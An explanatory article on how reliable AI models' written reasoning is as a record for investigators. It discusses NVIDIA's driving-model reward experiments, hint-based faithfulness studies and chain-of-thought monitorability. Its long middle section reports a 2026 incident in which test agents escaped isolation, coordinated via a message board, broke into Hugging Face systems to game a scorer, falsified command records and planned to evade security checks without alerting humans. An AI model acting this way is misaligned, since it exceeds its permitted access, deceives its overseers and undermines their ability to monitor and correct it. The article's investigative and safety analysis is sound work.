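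For the first reward, another AI model compared each text with the label and graded the quality of the reasons from 0 to 5. The second reward was for consistency between the text and the planned path. Software translated the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and compared the two by fixed rules. The reward was 1 if they matched in both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the rules found no recognisable decision in the text. The third reward covered safety. The table gives the results for a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

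| Training | Grade of the reasons (0–5) | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row matters most to anyone who plans to rely on such a log. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for giving good reasons, the grade for its reasons rose by almost half, but the reasons matched its paths less often than before. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have thought the model had become much more transparent.

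With the consistency reward, the score rose to 0.85. If the score is the share of texts that match the path, about one in seven still did not. Some of these may have been unclear rather than mismatched, since unclear texts also score 0.

On a powerful graphics processor, the model needed 99 milliseconds for each decision, including 70 to write the explanation. At 50 km/h, the car travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which leaves almost no time for a longer explanation. The text needs little storage, however. Forty tokens take roughly 160 bytes, so ten decisions a second would produce less than 6 megabytes an hour.

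### What the consistency score leaves open

Suppose the text is "slowing down for the pedestrian on the right" and the path slows down. The rules compare only the slowing, so the text would get the same score if the car was braking for the brake lights ahead and the pedestrian had no effect. The grade for the reasons wouldn't reveal this either, because it compares the text with a label from an annotator who knew nothing about what happened inside the network.

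A replay could test whether the stated reason affects the path. An engineer would keep the images, change the text, for example to "slowing down for the car ahead", and have the model plan the path again. If the path stays the same, mentioning the pedestrian in the text made no difference to it. The engineer would then restore the text, remove the pedestrian from the images, and see whether the path changes. The word "slowing" may well affect the path while the stated reason does not. The log would then reliably record the plan but not its cause.

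NVIDIA reports that the reasons improve driving. In difficult recorded scenes, the planned paths were about 12 percent closer to the real ones than those of a model trained to produce only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, which is well within the margin of error. These results suggest that writing the reasons helps the model drive, but the benefit could also come from training on the labels, which may have taught the network to give more weight to pedestrians and signs, whether or not it writes about them on the road.

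The labels also include only the factors that influenced the decision. This keeps the texts short but makes omissions hard to interpret. If a pedestrian is missing from the text, the network may have failed to detect her, or detected her and treated her as irrelevant. After the crash with the pedestrian in the dark coat, the investigator would probably find a text about keeping to the lane on a clear road, and would still have to find out why the pedestrian was left out.

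NVIDIA has since added Alpamayo 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super to the family, according to its *LLM Info*. Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in May 2026, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA explains that its path network works from the "internal representation" of the part that reasons. The written reasoning can shape that representation, but so can everything else the model has processed. DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* reports that the model ranked first among nearly 40 on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, but a model can answer such questions well and still give the wrong reason for its own path.

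The largest models may never drive a car. Alpamayo 2 Super took about five seconds to produce its paths in the comparison with BADAS-3.0. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, Alpamayo models are meant to be teachers that developers use to derive smaller models for cars. If the smaller model writes no text, an investigator could run the teacher on the recorded images, but the reasons it gave would explain the teacher's decision, not the car's.

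### Experiments with hints

Most research on whether written reasons are faithful concerns language models that answer questions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an influential 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. An auditor who relied on these mentions in Claude's logs would therefore have missed about three quarters of the cases in which a hint changed the answer.

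*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that the test has a weakness, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It describes a typical hint, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen option other than the model's first answer. The professor's opinion might lead the model to reconsider option B, find a decent argument for it, and choose B because of that argument. The model's written reasoning would then be true but incomplete. Searching for the hint's words can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

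An incomplete account can be as bad for an investigator as a false one. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell from the text what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, and this varies sharply between model families.

*Lie to Me* also reviews an older method, in which researchers change the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it. If the answer stays the same after they remove the second half of the text, it did not depend on that half. Such tests suggest that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. Another study in the review found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind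 of hint and one set of questions. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a faithfulness figure from a question-answering model, or even on one from its own model in different traffic.

The reasons that driving models write down can also be incomplete. In the pilot experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues, disturbances such as fog sometimes shifted the planned path but not the written reasons. Those reasons may still be true, but if they stay the same, that is poor evidence that the decision did too.

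### The records of the July 2026 break-in

Software agents, language models that run commands on computers by themselves, probably provided the largest test so far of such logs in an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

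OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received two main sets of records:

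- about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' commands and their unedited chains of thought;
- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which contained some 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, they totaled 2.6 billion, or about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all.

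Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Although the log was in plain English, their findings thus depended partly on the reliability of the model interpreting it. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. It was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

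The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing overall, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the message board.

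About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, because agents had experimented with falsifying them. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. The false records are a reason for engineers to write the log somewhere the logged system cannot access. An agent that can run commands may well have access to its recorder, unlike a driving network that only outputs a path.

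### What the investigators could settle

At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Their actions were consistent with that explanation, but their chains of thought pointed to a different main reason. Wijk and colleagues had the analysis model tag the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

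| Expressed reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 percent by finding solutions or transcripts, so the earlier account was partly right. The commands alone could hardly have distinguished the two motives, because copying a private dataset looks much the same whether the agent is looking for an answer or for information about how the test is marked. However, the investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail.

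The texts also showed that many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and that they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. Much of the agents' effort would have looked pointless to anyone who didn't know about this assumption. It also suggests that the attack might not have happened if the agents had not expected such a check, because they would have had far less reason to study the scorer.

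Nobody could test that claim. The investigators had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers had none either. The investigators had the agents' stated reasons in great detail, but without the model they could not run the kind of replay that an engineer could use on a driving model, changing a reason to see whether the behaviour changed with it.

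The records were the strongest evidence where agents wrote something against their own interest. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. These entries make it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

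Gaps in the texts were much harder to interpret. The texts contained many plans for avoiding automatic security checks but only rare and weak ones for hiding from people. The agents may have had few such plans or left them out of the text, or the analysis model may have missed them. Wijk and colleagues state that their searches cannot rule out stronger cases. Even the passages they did find were often hard to understand without a lot of context, because the agents wrote in clipped phrases and private abbreviations.

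The transcripts also did not show why the models tended to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, but that was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI itself looked further back and dates the start of the behaviour to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A chain of thought, like a replay, can at best explain why the model made a decision, not how training produced a model that would make it.

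OpenAI could probably have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the company's guardrails for released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also plans more automatic monitoring of chains of thought, in which another model would read the log as it is written.

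### Why keep logs that may be unfaithful?

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting harder. The Stack reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with the company's earlier models. A critic could reasonably conclude that companies should stop treating written reasoning as safety evidence. A fluent but wrong reason may be more dangerous than none, because an investigator who believes it may stop looking.

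This is a good reason not to rely on the text alone, but a weak reason to discard it. In the July investigation, the text gave investigators a motive that they could compare with the messages and commands, and that they would have had little chance of finding otherwise. If a car's text mentioned a pedestrian and its path then went straight through her position, engineers would immediately know to examine the planning. If the text gave a false reason, a replay could expose it, and the engineers would have lost a few hours. An attribution map can also suggest what to test, but it only ranks input features, whereas a text can contain a plan or a mistaken belief.

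Investigators should pay attention to an admission in the log, but they should not treat a missing reason as evidence that clears the system. Missing reasons were not reliable evidence in the hint experiments, the driving clips with added fog or the search for hidden plans.

Training can also make the log less reliable. In NVIDIA's experiment, rewarding good reasons without checking them against the path made the texts more convincing but less accurate. Similarly, if a developer penalises every text that mentions a forbidden action, the model may stop mentioning the action but continue to take it. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead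 work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. For cars or medical devices, such a standard could at least require manufacturers to disclose which rewards they applied to the text.

A car manufacturer should keep the images and not just the text, even though the text takes up little storage. Engineers can regenerate the text from the images if they have the same model and random settings, but they can't recover the images from 40 tokens. For software agents, the model itself may become unavailable. If OpenAI had kept its research model available, the investigators could have tested what a thousand agents would have done if they hadn't believed someone was reading their transcripts.
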